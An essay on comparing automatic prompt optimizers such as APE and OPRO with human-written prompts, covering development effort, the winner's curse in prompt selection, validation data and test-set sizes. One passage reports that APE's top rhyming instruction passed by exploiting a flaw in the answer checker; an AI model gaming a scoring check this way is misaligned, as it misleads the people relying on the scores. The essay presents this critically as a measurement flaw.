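# Automatic prompt optimizers compared with expert-written prompts at equal development effort

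## How prompts are developed and what equal effort means

Automatic prompt optimizers are programs that search for prompts that improve a language model's performance on a task. They propose prompts, score them on examples with known answers, and keep the best. Researchers who build optimizers often compare the best prompt with one a person wrote, and often report that the optimizer's prompt does better. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) made a similar claim in the title of the paper that introduced APE, an early optimizer, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*.

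When an automatic optimizer outscores an expert, what we can learn from the result depends on what each had to work with. The optimizer may try hundreds of prompts against labelled data, while the expert writes one prompt and never learns how it scores. The optimizer's lead could then come from better writing or just from more work, and we can't tell which from the final score. To find out, we have to count the effort on both sides, which requires defining some terms and using a little statistics.

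### Prompts, models and data

A prompt is the text that a language model receives with each input. Suppose an online shop wants a model to sort customers' emails into billing, delivery and returns. Its prompt could be an instruction ("Name the department that should answer this email") or a few demonstrations, which are worked examples, here emails with the right department after each. Many prompts combine the two. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field and its vocabulary, calls demonstrations "exemplars" and distinguishes a prompt from its template, the fixed text with a gap for each new input. Strictly speaking, people develop the template, though most writers call that the prompt too.

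The target model uses the finished prompt, and the optimizer model writes the candidates. One model can do both jobs, but using a stronger model as the optimizer can make a large difference. In Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote its own instruction for sorting questions by type. Its accuracy rose by 14 to 24 points, depending on how many examples it had for choosing between rewrites. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions instead, the smaller model gained 26 to 33 points.

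Developers divide their labelled examples (inputs with the right answer attached) into three sets. They use the training set to study errors and to find examples to copy into the prompt as demonstrations, the validation set to choose between candidate prompts, and the test set only to score the chosen prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separation matters even though nobody is training the model, because the top-scoring prompt tends to be one that happens to suit those particular examples, which makes its score too high.

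The share of examples set aside for validation varies. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), the paper behind the optimizer OPRO, uses no validation set by default. The documentation of DSPy, an open-source framework with several built-in optimizers, suggests using 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation, which is often the reverse of the split used for neural networks.

### The optimizer's loop and the writer's loop

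Most optimizers share one design, as *GAAPO* (2025) notes when introducing its own optimizer. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. The program starts with a seed prompt and runs the target model with it on the training set. It sends the wrong answers and the current prompt to the optimizer model and requests revised prompts. It scores the revisions on the validation set, keeps the best and repeats the process, at most three times in that study. It then evaluates the best prompt on the test set.

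A rollout is one run of the target model on one example under a candidate prompt. A selection step scores several candidates and keeps the best. Optimizers differ largely in how they generate candidates. APE, for instance, has a model infer the instruction behind a few input-output pairs, and OPRO has an optimizer model write new prompts based on earlier ones and their scores.

People write prompts in a similar loop of drafting, inspecting the errors and revising. Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as repeatedly running a prompt on a dataset, evaluating the outputs and modifying the prompt. Desmond and Brachman (2024) analysed prompt-editing sessions for IBM Research in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, and stress that prompts for complex tasks take skill, knowledge and a lot of iteration.

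Human practice differs from the program's in how prompts are scored. Practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described an endless cycle of new failures and revisions, and one had spent two months only tuning prompts. They checked their prompts often, but mostly judged the results by feel. One ran roughly 100 queries and, if the results looked good, stopped revising the prompt.

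Reading outputs one at a time helps a person find out why a prompt fails, but it is a poor way to detect a two-point difference between drafts. Someone who relies on it therefore writes drafts and inspects their outputs, but does hardly any selection among the drafts. An experimenter can remove inspection too by asking for a single draft and running it directly on the test set.

### Six parts of effort

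Development effort is everything that goes into a prompt before the test. Six parts of it are worth recording separately.

The number of candidate prompts tried is the easiest measure of effort to log for a program, but few people count their drafts. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), which introduced the optimizer GRACE, allowed GRACE 80 prompts and its rivals about 300, and notes that OPRO's designers intended searches of about 1,600.

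The count of labelled examples includes the optimizer's full training and validation sets and, for a human writer, every labelled example they read while drafting. Rollouts are counted separately. Testing 50 candidates on 50 examples each would take 2,500 rollouts, but many optimizers drop weak candidates after a handful of examples, so the total can't be calculated from the number of candidates and examples alone. A human writer also uses one rollout for each input they try a draft on.

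Working time means hours of human work, on either side. The hours a program runs unattended belong in a column of their own.

Subject knowledge has no natural unit of measurement. A clerk at the shop may know that customers write "refund" when they want an exchange, and can put that in the instruction without seeing any labelled emails. Researchers can at least record the writer's occupation, years of practice and reading material. They should also say whether their expert is skilled in prompting or in the subject, because a good radiologist may never have written a prompt.

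The last part is help from models. Optimizers use models by design, but people use them too. One developer in *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023) used GPT-4 as a sounding board and asked the model whether each prompt was clear. A prompt labeled "human" in a table may therefore be partly a model's work.

### The human labour in an optimizer run

Automatic prompt optimizers automate the search for a prompt. According to DSPy's documentation, a person first supplies a program, some training inputs and a metric, which is a function that scores the program's output.

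The training inputs may need labels. According to the documentation, an optimizer can start with as few as 5 or 10 inputs and often gets substantial value from 30, but users should aim for at least 300. If the shop's clerk needs a minute per email, labeling 300 emails takes five hours, which is plenty of time to write and revise a prompt by hand. Labels that already exist add no effort to the project, but the human writer could have used them too.

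Defining the metric also takes work. For sorting emails, it just checks whether each email went to the right department. For summaries or medical advice, somebody has to decide what a good answer is and express that as a rule, which DSPy's guide describes as an iterative process that requires looking at data and outputs. Doing this teaches a person much of what a prompt writer needs to know. The same documentation advises users who are dissatisfied after a run to revisit their task definition, data and metric, so people keep revising by hand between optimizer runs.

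An optimizer's measured gain also depends on the seed prompt. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used the optimizer GEPA on competitive programming problems. Their seed told the model to think step by step and follow the required format. The winning prompt added detailed rules for reading input, a list of edge cases and a strict output format, and accuracy on the 50 validation examples rose from 20% to 82%. That gain is too large to be luck, but the baseline was a vague instruction, and no human writer in the experiment had the same failures to learn from. On the study's mathematics benchmark, the seed already did nearly as well as possible and GEPA failed to improve on it, so the researchers used a hand-written prompt that did slightly better.

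An optimizer that starts from a carefully written seed prompt benefits from the human work that went into it, while a careless seed makes the optimizer's improvement look large. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started every optimizer in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* from the five words "You are a helpful assistant." This is fair between optimizers, but a gain over that seed doesn't show how they compare with people who write prompts.

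### Equal in what

The six parts can't be converted into a single unit, even when comparing two programs. *SEPO* (2026), named after the optimizer it introduces, counts the tokens used to write prompts separately from those the target model consumes. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill. OPRO and MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimizers, used 10 to 20 times as many prompt-writing tokens as SEPO, while GEPA used many target-model tokens. Counting only one kind of token therefore favors programs that mostly use the other. *No Loss, No Gain* similarly observes that most calls go to scoring, but each call to the optimizer model costs more.

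A cap on rollouts also favors some optimizers over others. Liu and colleagues gave six optimizers 250 target-model calls each and did not count calls to the optimizer model. GEPA, whose opening validation pass can use up several hundred calls, returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs. The researchers' own optimizer, designed for small budgets, did so in 13%. The number of revisions attempted can also differ widely for the same number of rollouts. In Hu and Tang's experiments, after 1,000 scoring calls, GEPA with 256 validation examples had found only three candidates and had attempted a tenth as many revisions as GEPA with 16 examples.

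Equal effort between a program and a person can mean equal cost or an equal number of tries, and the two lead to very different comparisons. *SEPO* reports that its method costs $0.17 per experimental cell, against $1.66 for OPRO. If an expert's hour costs $60, one hour buys about 350 cells of SEPO or 36 of OPRO, so equal cost gives the program far more tries than the person. If both get fifty tries, a person who spends a quarter of an hour on each draft needs twelve and a half hours. Neither measure counts the years the expert spent learning the subject, or the training that gave the optimizer model similar knowledge.

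"Equal effort" can therefore mean at least four things, each of which answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who gets more out of the same labelled examples? | Tries, hours, money |
| Tries | Who writes better prompts, draft for draft? | Hours; information from earlier errors |
| Cost | Which is the better purchase? | Tries, perhaps by a factor of hundreds |
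| Time | Who is ahead at the deadline? | Tries, rollouts, money |

Leins and colleagues needed to equalize prompt-development effort when comparing several ways of combining model calls, each of which required its own prompts. They argue that manual prompting is too loosely controlled for this, because one method may get more revisions or more of the researcher's knowledge than another, and there is no fixed stopping point. They instead had GEPA write the prompts for every method, with the same limit of 750 scoring calls and the same token allowance, in which an output token counted four times as much as an input token. This standardizes effort by removing the human prompt writer, so it can't be used to compare human-written prompts with optimized ones.

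### The best of fifty

The number of tries matters especially because picking the highest-scoring prompt raises the measured score even when the prompts are no better. Suppose fifty prompts are each scored on 50 examples, and all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would be right 70% of the time over an endless supply of examples. A score on *n* examples varies around the true accuracy *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. The highest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt would typically score about 15 points above the average prompt despite having the same true accuracy.

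Real drafts differ in quality, so suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding the variance from measurement noise gives the measured scores a standard deviation of √(5² + 6.5²), or 8.2 points, and the winner leads the average by 2.25 × 8.2, or about 18 points. True differences make up 25/67, or 37%, of the total variance, and the same share of the lead is real. The real gain is therefore about 7 points, and the other 11 or 12 points are luck.

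Hu and Tang adapt the general formula from animal breeding. The real gain from keeping the best-scoring of *K* prompts is κ*s*²/√(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, *e* is that of the noise, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. The results below are for other budgets, again with *s* at 5 points.

| Drafts | Examples per draft | Rollouts | Winner's apparent lead | Real gain |
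|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unscored | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 18.4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A separate test set removes the luck and leaves the real gain. In the example, one author wrote all fifty drafts, so the gain over that author's average draft comes from selection rather than better writing. A person allowed only one unscored draft misses that gain. An optimizer that writes no better than that person but tries fifty prompts would therefore win by 7 points, even on a flawless test. Letting the person score five drafts would recover about half of those points with a tenth of the rollouts.

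The example is simplified. An optimizer usually scores its candidates on the same examples, so a hard set lowers every candidate's score. If all fifty candidates share half of the noise variance, the real gain rises to about 8 points and the part due to luck falls to about 7. The spread of 5 points is also an assumption. With a spread of 2, the real gain is only slightly more than 1 point. Finally, revisions are not independent draws. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence seed often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace.

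In practice, luck inflates scores by about as much as the arithmetic suggests. In a study whose design Hu and Tang fixed in advance, programs that selected prompts on 16 examples finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 fresh examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) also warns that small validation subsets lead to wrong choices between prompts.

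### Results as a function of budget

A single score doesn't show any of this, and researchers faced the same problem before prompts mattered much. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) addressed it for hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training a model. Researchers usually tried many settings, kept the best and reported its test score. The paper proposed instead reporting the expected validation score of the best setting found, as a curve over the number of settings tried.

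The curve requires no extra experiments. The best of *n* independent trials scores at most *v* only if all *n* do, which has probability P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ. The scores already collected give an estimate of P, and the expected best is the sum over all scores *v* of *v* × [P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(V < *v*)ⁿ]. Suppose four drafts score 60, 65, 70 and 80. The expected score of one random draft is their mean, 68.8, and the expected best of two is 72.8.

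That second figure is slightly too low, because the formula can pick the same draft twice. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this bias is always downward and offered a version that averages over distinct pairs, which gives 74.2 here. They also found that the usual resampling method gives poor error bars for such curves. By 20 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 70% of the time.

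Which of two methods performs better can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple classifier, was better than a neural network at grading the sentiment of sentences when the budget was below about 10 trials, but worse with larger budgets. They conclude that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more budget would not change the conclusion, whereas if the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget may be the cause. By the same reasoning, a single human draft that beats an optimizer is strong evidence for the human, but an optimizer that beats a single human draft after 2,500 rollouts is weak evidence that the optimizer writes better prompts.

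Even with these curves, Dodge and colleagues write, "there may be no simple way" to make a comparison fair, since past human experience narrows the search for familiar methods and nobody can measure by how much. Their formula also assumes independent trials. A person's revisions build on one another, as do most optimizers' candidates, so an accurate curve for prompts requires repeating the whole process at each budget. Researchers can at least report the number of trials, but only 10% of fifty randomly chosen papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018 did so.

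### Validation data that nobody counted

Trying out different prompts helps only if there are labelled examples to score them on, and those examples are easy to overlook when counting development effort. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, raised this objection to claims that language models learn a task from a handful of examples. The prompts contained only a handful, but researchers had often used large held-out sets to choose the wording. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, and reserve the term true few-shot learning for cases where the handful is all the researchers have.

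They tested how much the uncounted data had contributed. Nine language models completed factual statements of 41 kinds, such as where a person was born, with about twelve ready-made prompts for each kind. They chose prompts by two standard statistical criteria, using only five labelled examples. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best available ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. Using more examples, up to 40, brought no consistent improvement. Part of the gap may be luck, because they identified the "best" prompts by the same accuracy scores they then reported. But the result agrees in direction with the best-of-fifty formula, which predicts that selection gains less than 2 points with twelve prompts, five examples and a true spread of 5 points.

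As a remedy, they propose counting every example that influenced any decision and reporting every prompt considered. For an optimizer, the count includes the validation set. The rule also applies to people, since a researcher who has worked with a benchmark for a year before writing a "zero-shot" prompt for it, with no demonstrations, has already used a good deal of validation data.

### How large a test has to be

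Once both sides have put in equal effort, in whichever sense, their finished prompts are compared on the test set. Published differences are often a few points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for the number of examples needed to detect a difference δ: *n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × variance/δ². For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

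Detecting a 3-point difference near 80% accuracy takes about 2,800 examples per prompt if each prompt is tested on separate examples. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 for each prompt, or 0.32 together, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.32/0.0009. If both prompts are tested on the same examples, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If these make up 10% of the total, the variance is about 0.10 and about 870 examples are enough. In Hu and Tang's data, the corresponding variance for rewrites of one instruction ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, which would require between 260 and 1,740 examples. In Miller's example, also for 3 points, the requirement is 969.

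The formula also gives the smallest difference that a given test can reliably detect. With 200 shared examples and 10% disagreement, that difference is 6 points, or 11 without pairing. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated and the error bars are calculated correctly, and neither is safe to assume. Miller found that standard errors can triple after accounting for questions that share a text passage, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing (2026) in which typical evaluation software reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

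A large test set can show which of two particular prompts is better, but not whether optimizers beat experts in general. That requires testing prompts from many experts and many optimizer runs, because another expert would have written a different prompt and the same optimizer, run again, would have returned a different one. In Liu and colleagues' runs on their main target model, scores from repeated runs of the same optimizer had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.9 points, even when averaged over seven benchmarks.

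## APE and the annotators' instructions

Zhou and colleagues compared APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) with human-written text on 24 small language tasks, 21 tasks from a larger benchmark, a test of truthfulness, and arithmetic word problems. People had put much more work into the human text in some of these comparisons than in others, and APE's lead was smallest where they had put in the most.

### How APE works

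APE generates instructions from examples. For example, if the task is to make nouns plural, the developer might have pairs such as "cat" and "cats". APE puts five pairs into a template about a friend who received an instruction and wrote an output for each of five inputs. The template ends with "The instruction was", and the optimizer model completes the sentence. APE samples many completions, using several sets of pairs, to produce a pool of candidate instructions.

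From this pool APE tries to pick the instruction ρ* defined by

ρ* = argmax_ρ E[*f*(ρ, *Q*, *A*)]

where ρ is an instruction, *Q* an input, *A* its right answer and *f* the score on one example. The default score is execution accuracy, which for most tasks is 1 if the target model produces the right answer when it receives the instruction and the input, and 0 if it doesn't. So ρ* is the instruction with the highest expected accuracy over all the inputs the task could contain.

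APE estimates that expectation from labelled examples, but running every candidate on every example would take a lot of computation. It therefore scores all candidates on a small random subset, drops the weak ones, scores the rest on a fresh subset and updates their averages. When only a few candidates remain, it runs them on the whole training set and returns the highest-scoring one. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring candidates by the probability the target model assigned to the right answer, but execution accuracy predicted test results better.

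In an optional last step, a model writes variations on the best candidates, which are then scored the same way. This raised the average quality of the pool, but the top instruction usually stayed the same, so the researchers left the step out of most experiments. Without it, APE only samples candidates and selects among them, and doesn't study errors or revise instructions. Researchers in 2026 reused this method as a control for more elaborate optimizers.

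### From 19 tasks to 24

The main comparison used 24 tasks from *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2022). The tasks include finding the second letter of a word, adding two numbers, translating single words and judging whether a film review is positive. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was both the optimizer model and the target model.

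In the final version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that APE's instructions did at least as well as the human-written ones on all 24 tasks. The interquartile mean, the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for people.

In an earlier version of the paper, APE reached human level on 19 tasks, with an interquartile mean of 0.765. Zhou and colleagues put the number at 21 in a workshop abstract. They reached 24 after tuning APE's settings, including how many sets of examples it used and how many candidates it drew from each. They then reran it on the five tasks where it had fallen short. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 61% at picking the animals out of a list of words, and from 62% to 100% at putting sentences into the passive voice.

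On three of the five tasks, the new score was still between 0.1 and 1 point below the human score. It is reasonable to call these ties, since Honovich and colleagues set aside only 100 test examples per task, too few for such small differences to be meaningful. But the tuning was also development effort. APE's lead grew from 1.6 points before the tuning to 6.1 after it, and nobody went back to improve the human instructions on the tasks where they did badly.

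One of APE's 24 successes is also an artefact of the scoring. For the rhyming task, the program that checked answers accepted any word from the input's rhyme group, including the input itself. APE's winning instruction told the model to capitalize the first letter of the word, so the model repeated the word and scored 100%. An instruction that asked for a rhyme scored 55%. Four of the five instructions APE selected for this task benefited from the same flaw.

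### Who the "human prompt engineers" were

Zhou and colleagues call their human baseline "human prompt engineers". In a footnote, they identify the prompts as the gold annotations from *Instruction Induction*, which had been checked by hand for correctness.

Honovich and colleagues collected those annotations for a different purpose: they needed human reference answers to test whether a language model can infer a task from a few examples and describe it in words. The annotators were English-speaking college graduates. For each task, they saw five input-output pairs in the same template about a friend that the models received, and wrote down the instruction they inferred. The researchers collected ten instructions this way, read them all and discarded any that did not describe the task correctly.

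Honovich and colleagues describe no step in which an annotator tried an instruction on a model, saw a score or revised a draft. The annotators also weren't writing for a model. The paper defines a correct instruction as one that can guide humans to the expected output, and uses a model as a convenient substitute for human readers. The annotators were solving a puzzle, and the paper's description of them doesn't suggest that they were skilled at prompting. The tasks also required little subject knowledge.

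APE had many more test results to work with. By default, the tool that Zhou and colleagues released generates 50 candidate prompts and runs 20 rounds of scoring. Each round tests about a third of the candidates on five examples, which makes 1,600 rollouts in total. The paper's experiments may have used different settings, but this order of magnitude is typical. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Prompt-MII* that prompt search with programs such as APE takes 100 to 1,000 model calls per new task.

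| | Annotators | APE |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions per task | 10, none scored before use | 50 by default |
| Labelled examples | 5 per writer | Several sets of 5 for writing, more for scoring |
| Rollouts | None described | About 1,600 at the tool's default settings |
| Filter | Researchers removed incorrect instructions | Program kept the highest score |
| Second attempt | None | Five tasks, after tuning |

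The filter helped the human side by removing instructions that would have failed completely. But it checked only their meaning, and two instructions with the same meaning can perform quite differently.

Andrei Muresanu, one of APE's designers, later made a bolder claim in an interview for *Automating Tools for Prompt Engineering* in Communications of the ACM. He said that with a few examples, APE can equal or beat "teams of humans who are actively trying to find the best prompt." The annotators were not such a team, because they had no way of knowing which of two correct instructions was the better prompt.

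### One draft against fifty

*Instruction Induction* also compares people with a model at nearly equal effort, and the people did much better. Honovich and colleagues gave a second group of annotators five examples per task and kept every instruction they wrote, including the wrong ones. InstructGPT received the same kind of input and wrote one instruction for each set of examples. With InstructGPT as the target model, the human instructions scored 66.4 on average and the model's own scored 43.6.

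The model's instructions often did worse because they described the wrong task. For the passive voice, 98% were simply to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors." For antonyms, 60% were "Reverse the input", and the target model spelled the words backwards.

APE used the same model a few months later and overcame much of this by generating more candidates and discarding the bad ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the earlier method as a greedy version of APE, without search or selection, and APE beat it on every task. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose with diminishing returns as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 128, reaching the human level at 64. Zhou and colleagues chose 50 as the default based on these results.

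The researchers deliberately picked two tasks on which APE had done worse than people and four on which it had matched them, so the point at which APE catches up with people could differ on other tasks. Still, InstructGPT needed dozens of scored attempts to match instructions that nobody had scored. A typical draft by an annotator was better than a typical draft by InstructGPT, and APE made up the difference by selecting the attempts that scored best.

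In the best-of-fifty example, a writer limited to one draft lost about 7 points by having no other drafts to choose from, slightly more than APE's final lead. How much a person could gain from fifty scored drafts on these tasks depends on how much correct instructions differ in accuracy, and APE's own output gives some idea of that. InstructGPT was right 84% of the time when asked to "Find the second letter in each word", and 72% of the time when asked to write the letter that appears second in the word. Some of that gap may be noise, as each score has a standard error of about 4 points, but a writer couldn't tell from the meaning which version to prefer. On choosing the larger of two animals, four correct wordings all scored between 94% and 97%, so a writer with fifty tries would gain almost nothing there.

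Selecting among the human instructions would have been easy to test, since ten had already been collected for each task, though some were discarded. If we again assume that true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, scoring ten instructions on 100 training examples each and keeping the best would gain nearly 6 points, using 1,000 rollouts per task. This would roughly cancel APE's lead if the human score is an average over the annotations, as in Honovich and colleagues' evaluation. The true gain could be much smaller, because on several tasks nearly any correct instruction gets close to 100%.

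### Default prompts and a weak baseline

The second comparison tested APE against the default human prompts for 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. APE did better on 13 tasks, tied on 4 and did worse on 4, so Zhou and colleagues report human-level or better performance on 17 of 21. If APE and the default prompts were equally good, the 17 tasks without a tie would split 13 to 4 or more unevenly about 5% of the time, so APE probably has an advantage.

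However, a benchmark's default prompt is a weak baseline. It has to explain the task to any model someone might test and was not necessarily tuned for InstructGPT, whereas APE selected its prompts by testing them on the model that would use them.

For the third comparison, Zhou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common falsehoods. A model can avoid saying anything false by answering "No comment", so the benchmark also measures whether answers are informative. APE drew 200 candidate instructions from InstructGPT and scored them on 100 of the questions, using two models trained as judges. The researchers then averaged the ten best candidates' results on the other 717 questions. The only human-written prompt in the comparison was "help", from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA.

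With APE's instructions, over 40% of answers were both true and informative, compared with about 30% for the "help" prompt. A ten-point gap on 717 questions is too large to attribute to chance, and averaging the top ten instructions avoids reporting a single one that scored well by luck. But testing 200 candidates on 100 questions could take up to 20,000 rollouts, and the comparison included no search for a better human prompt. Zhou and colleagues concede that their result is unsurprising because the human baseline was "not carefully chosen", as other researchers had already pointed out. They also note that using 100 labelled questions to choose the instruction means this isn't true few-shot learning in Perez and colleagues' sense.

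The winning instructions were quite ordinary. One of the best told the model that it was an artificial intelligence created to answer questions about the world, and that it must answer them to the best of its ability. With this instruction, the model gave answers that were both true and informative 44% of the time. Another asked for one-sentence answers that were "both correct and helpful", and the rate was 40%. A person could easily have written either instruction, but would have had to run the tests to learn these rates.

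The choice of score mattered more than the wording. When APE selected for truth alone, one of its top instructions told the model not to answer questions about religion, politics or personal opinion. 95% of the answers were true, but only 22% were informative and 17% were both. A person had to notice this and decide that truth alone was the wrong target, which is part of the work of defining a metric.

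### A phrase that had already won a contest

The human-written text in the last comparison had also gone through a selection step. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that models solve more arithmetic problems when the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step." Zhou and colleagues took worked solutions from that research, removed those with wrong answers and used APE to search for a better phrase. APE returned a longer one that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure the answer is right.

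On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the new phrase raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0%. On MultiArith, a simpler set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.0%. Across twelve reasoning tasks, the new phrase improved on the old one in six and nearly matched it in four.

The human phrase was the best of at least nine that people had proposed. The table below gives the MultiArith scores for those phrases, APE's phrase, and a prompt with no added phrase.

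| Phrase | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| APE's phrase | 82.0% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | 55.7% |
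| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |

The nine human phrases average 67.0%. If Zhou and colleagues had compared APE's phrase with a typical human one, they would have reported a lead of 15 points instead of 3.3. Trying nine phrases and keeping the best removed most of that lead, even though APE usually tries far more.

The remaining 2.3-point difference may be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores near 42% is about 1.9 points when the scores are treated as independent. A paired comparison would need the individual answers. APE's search also drew on solutions from the research that had established the human phrase, so APE was improving on earlier human work. The OPRO paper later examined whether APE's phrase helps other models, using Google's PaLM 2.

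### The case for APE

Most of these objections concern whether APE writes better instructions than people do. Zhou and colleagues wanted to reduce the human effort of creating and checking instructions, and for that purpose the program's many tries are not an unfair advantage. Muresanu told Communications of the ACM that people need a lot of time to think of prompts and then test them all. At one minute per draft, a person would need 20 hours to write fifty instructions for each of the 24 tasks, not counting the time to score them. If a program can reach the same accuracy without supervision, a developer with labelled examples may not care how many drafts it discarded.

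Matching the annotators' instructions with only examples and a way to score answers, as APE did, was also an achievement in 2022. Nobody had optimized those instructions, but they were known to be correct. Shortly before, single drafts from the same model had reached only 65.7% of human performance.

There is also some evidence that a program can find prompts that people would miss. Zhou and colleagues also had the original GPT-3, which follows human instructions poorly, generate prompts for itself. Many of these read like nonsense. One that did well on film reviews began with a request for a reaction to the film *Julie & Julia*, followed by several example reviews with their labels. On GPT-3, such prompts performed much better than the human instructions. But the advantage was specific to the model. Accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers moved prompts from GPT-3 to InstructGPT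 or the other way round.

APE still needed some human labour. Honovich and colleagues had chosen the template about the friend by showing people several versions and asking which was clearest. Zhou and colleagues tuned the settings, and a person had to recognize that capitalizing a word is not the same as finding a rhyme. The tasks also left little labour to save, because Honovich and colleagues deliberately chose ones with clear, simple instructions, most of which fit into one short sentence. They expected something like detailed annotation guidelines to be harder to infer from a handful of examples. An expert's time and knowledge would matter most for prompts of that kind, which APE's experiments did not include.

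## OPRO and the phrase "Let's think step by step"

APE drafts all its candidate prompts before scoring any of them. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which appeared a year later, gives the optimizer model the scores of earlier prompts and asks for a better one. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared OPRO's prompts mainly with "Let's think step by step", the phrase that APE had narrowly beaten. They reported that OPRO's prompts scored up to 8 points higher on grade-school arithmetic and up to 50 points higher on other reasoning tasks. However, the phrase had outperformed other prompts on a different model, and it was a poor prompt for many of the other tasks.

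### How the meta-prompt works

OPRO prompts the optimizer model with a template called the meta-prompt. It lists the 20 best instructions so far with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best. It then gives three training questions with their answers and a marker showing where the instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

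At each step, the program sends the meta-prompt eight times, with randomness set high so that the replies differ. It runs the target model with each of the eight new instructions on a fixed set of training questions, adds the instructions and their scores to the list, and keeps the 20 highest-scoring instructions. By default, it runs 200 steps.

One run on the GSM8K word problems started from "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the training questions right. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4 and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The run produced its most famous prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at step 107.

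OPRO seems to use the scores to guide its search, rather than just picking the best of many independent drafts. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions in a single step, none beat the seed prompt, which got 60.8% on the test set. The normal procedure reached 76.3% with about as many candidates. This was one comparison on GSM8K, though a task about sports showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

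OPRO uses errors less than a person would. The optimizer model receives accuracies and a few sample questions, but no record of what went wrong. Yang and colleagues tried showing it questions that earlier instructions had failed on, and the results were about the same. They also worded the meta-prompts differently for different optimizer models, because each model worked best with its own style. That is prompt engineering by hand and should count as human labour.

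### The effort on each side

OPRO generates eight instructions at each of 200 steps, for up to 1,600 candidates. On GSM8K, it scored each candidate on 3.5% of the 7,473 training questions, or about 260, so a full run could take about 420,000 rollouts. But within at most 48 candidates, or about 12,500 rollouts, OPRO found "Let's do the math!", which had a test accuracy 4.5 points higher than the human-written "Let's think step by step."

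Other researchers have since run OPRO on smaller budgets. *ORPP* (2025) gave OPRO ten rounds of eight candidates on 200 examples, or 16,000 rollouts. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reduced OPRO's scoring to ten examples per step because of its cost. A poor result for OPRO in such a study may therefore reflect the smaller budget.

The human-written phrase "Let's think step by step" comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues' *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They were machine-learning researchers, so they were skilled in prompting, but they wanted to show that a single phrase, with no demonstrations, could make models reason across twelve datasets. They weren't trying to write the best prompt for any one task.

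| | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written for | Reasoning tasks in general | One dataset and one target model |
| Wordings tried | At least nine, on InstructGPT | Up to 1,600 per run |
| Labelled GSM8K questions used to choose the wording | None described | About 260 |
| Rollouts on the new target model before the test | None | Up to about 420,000 |
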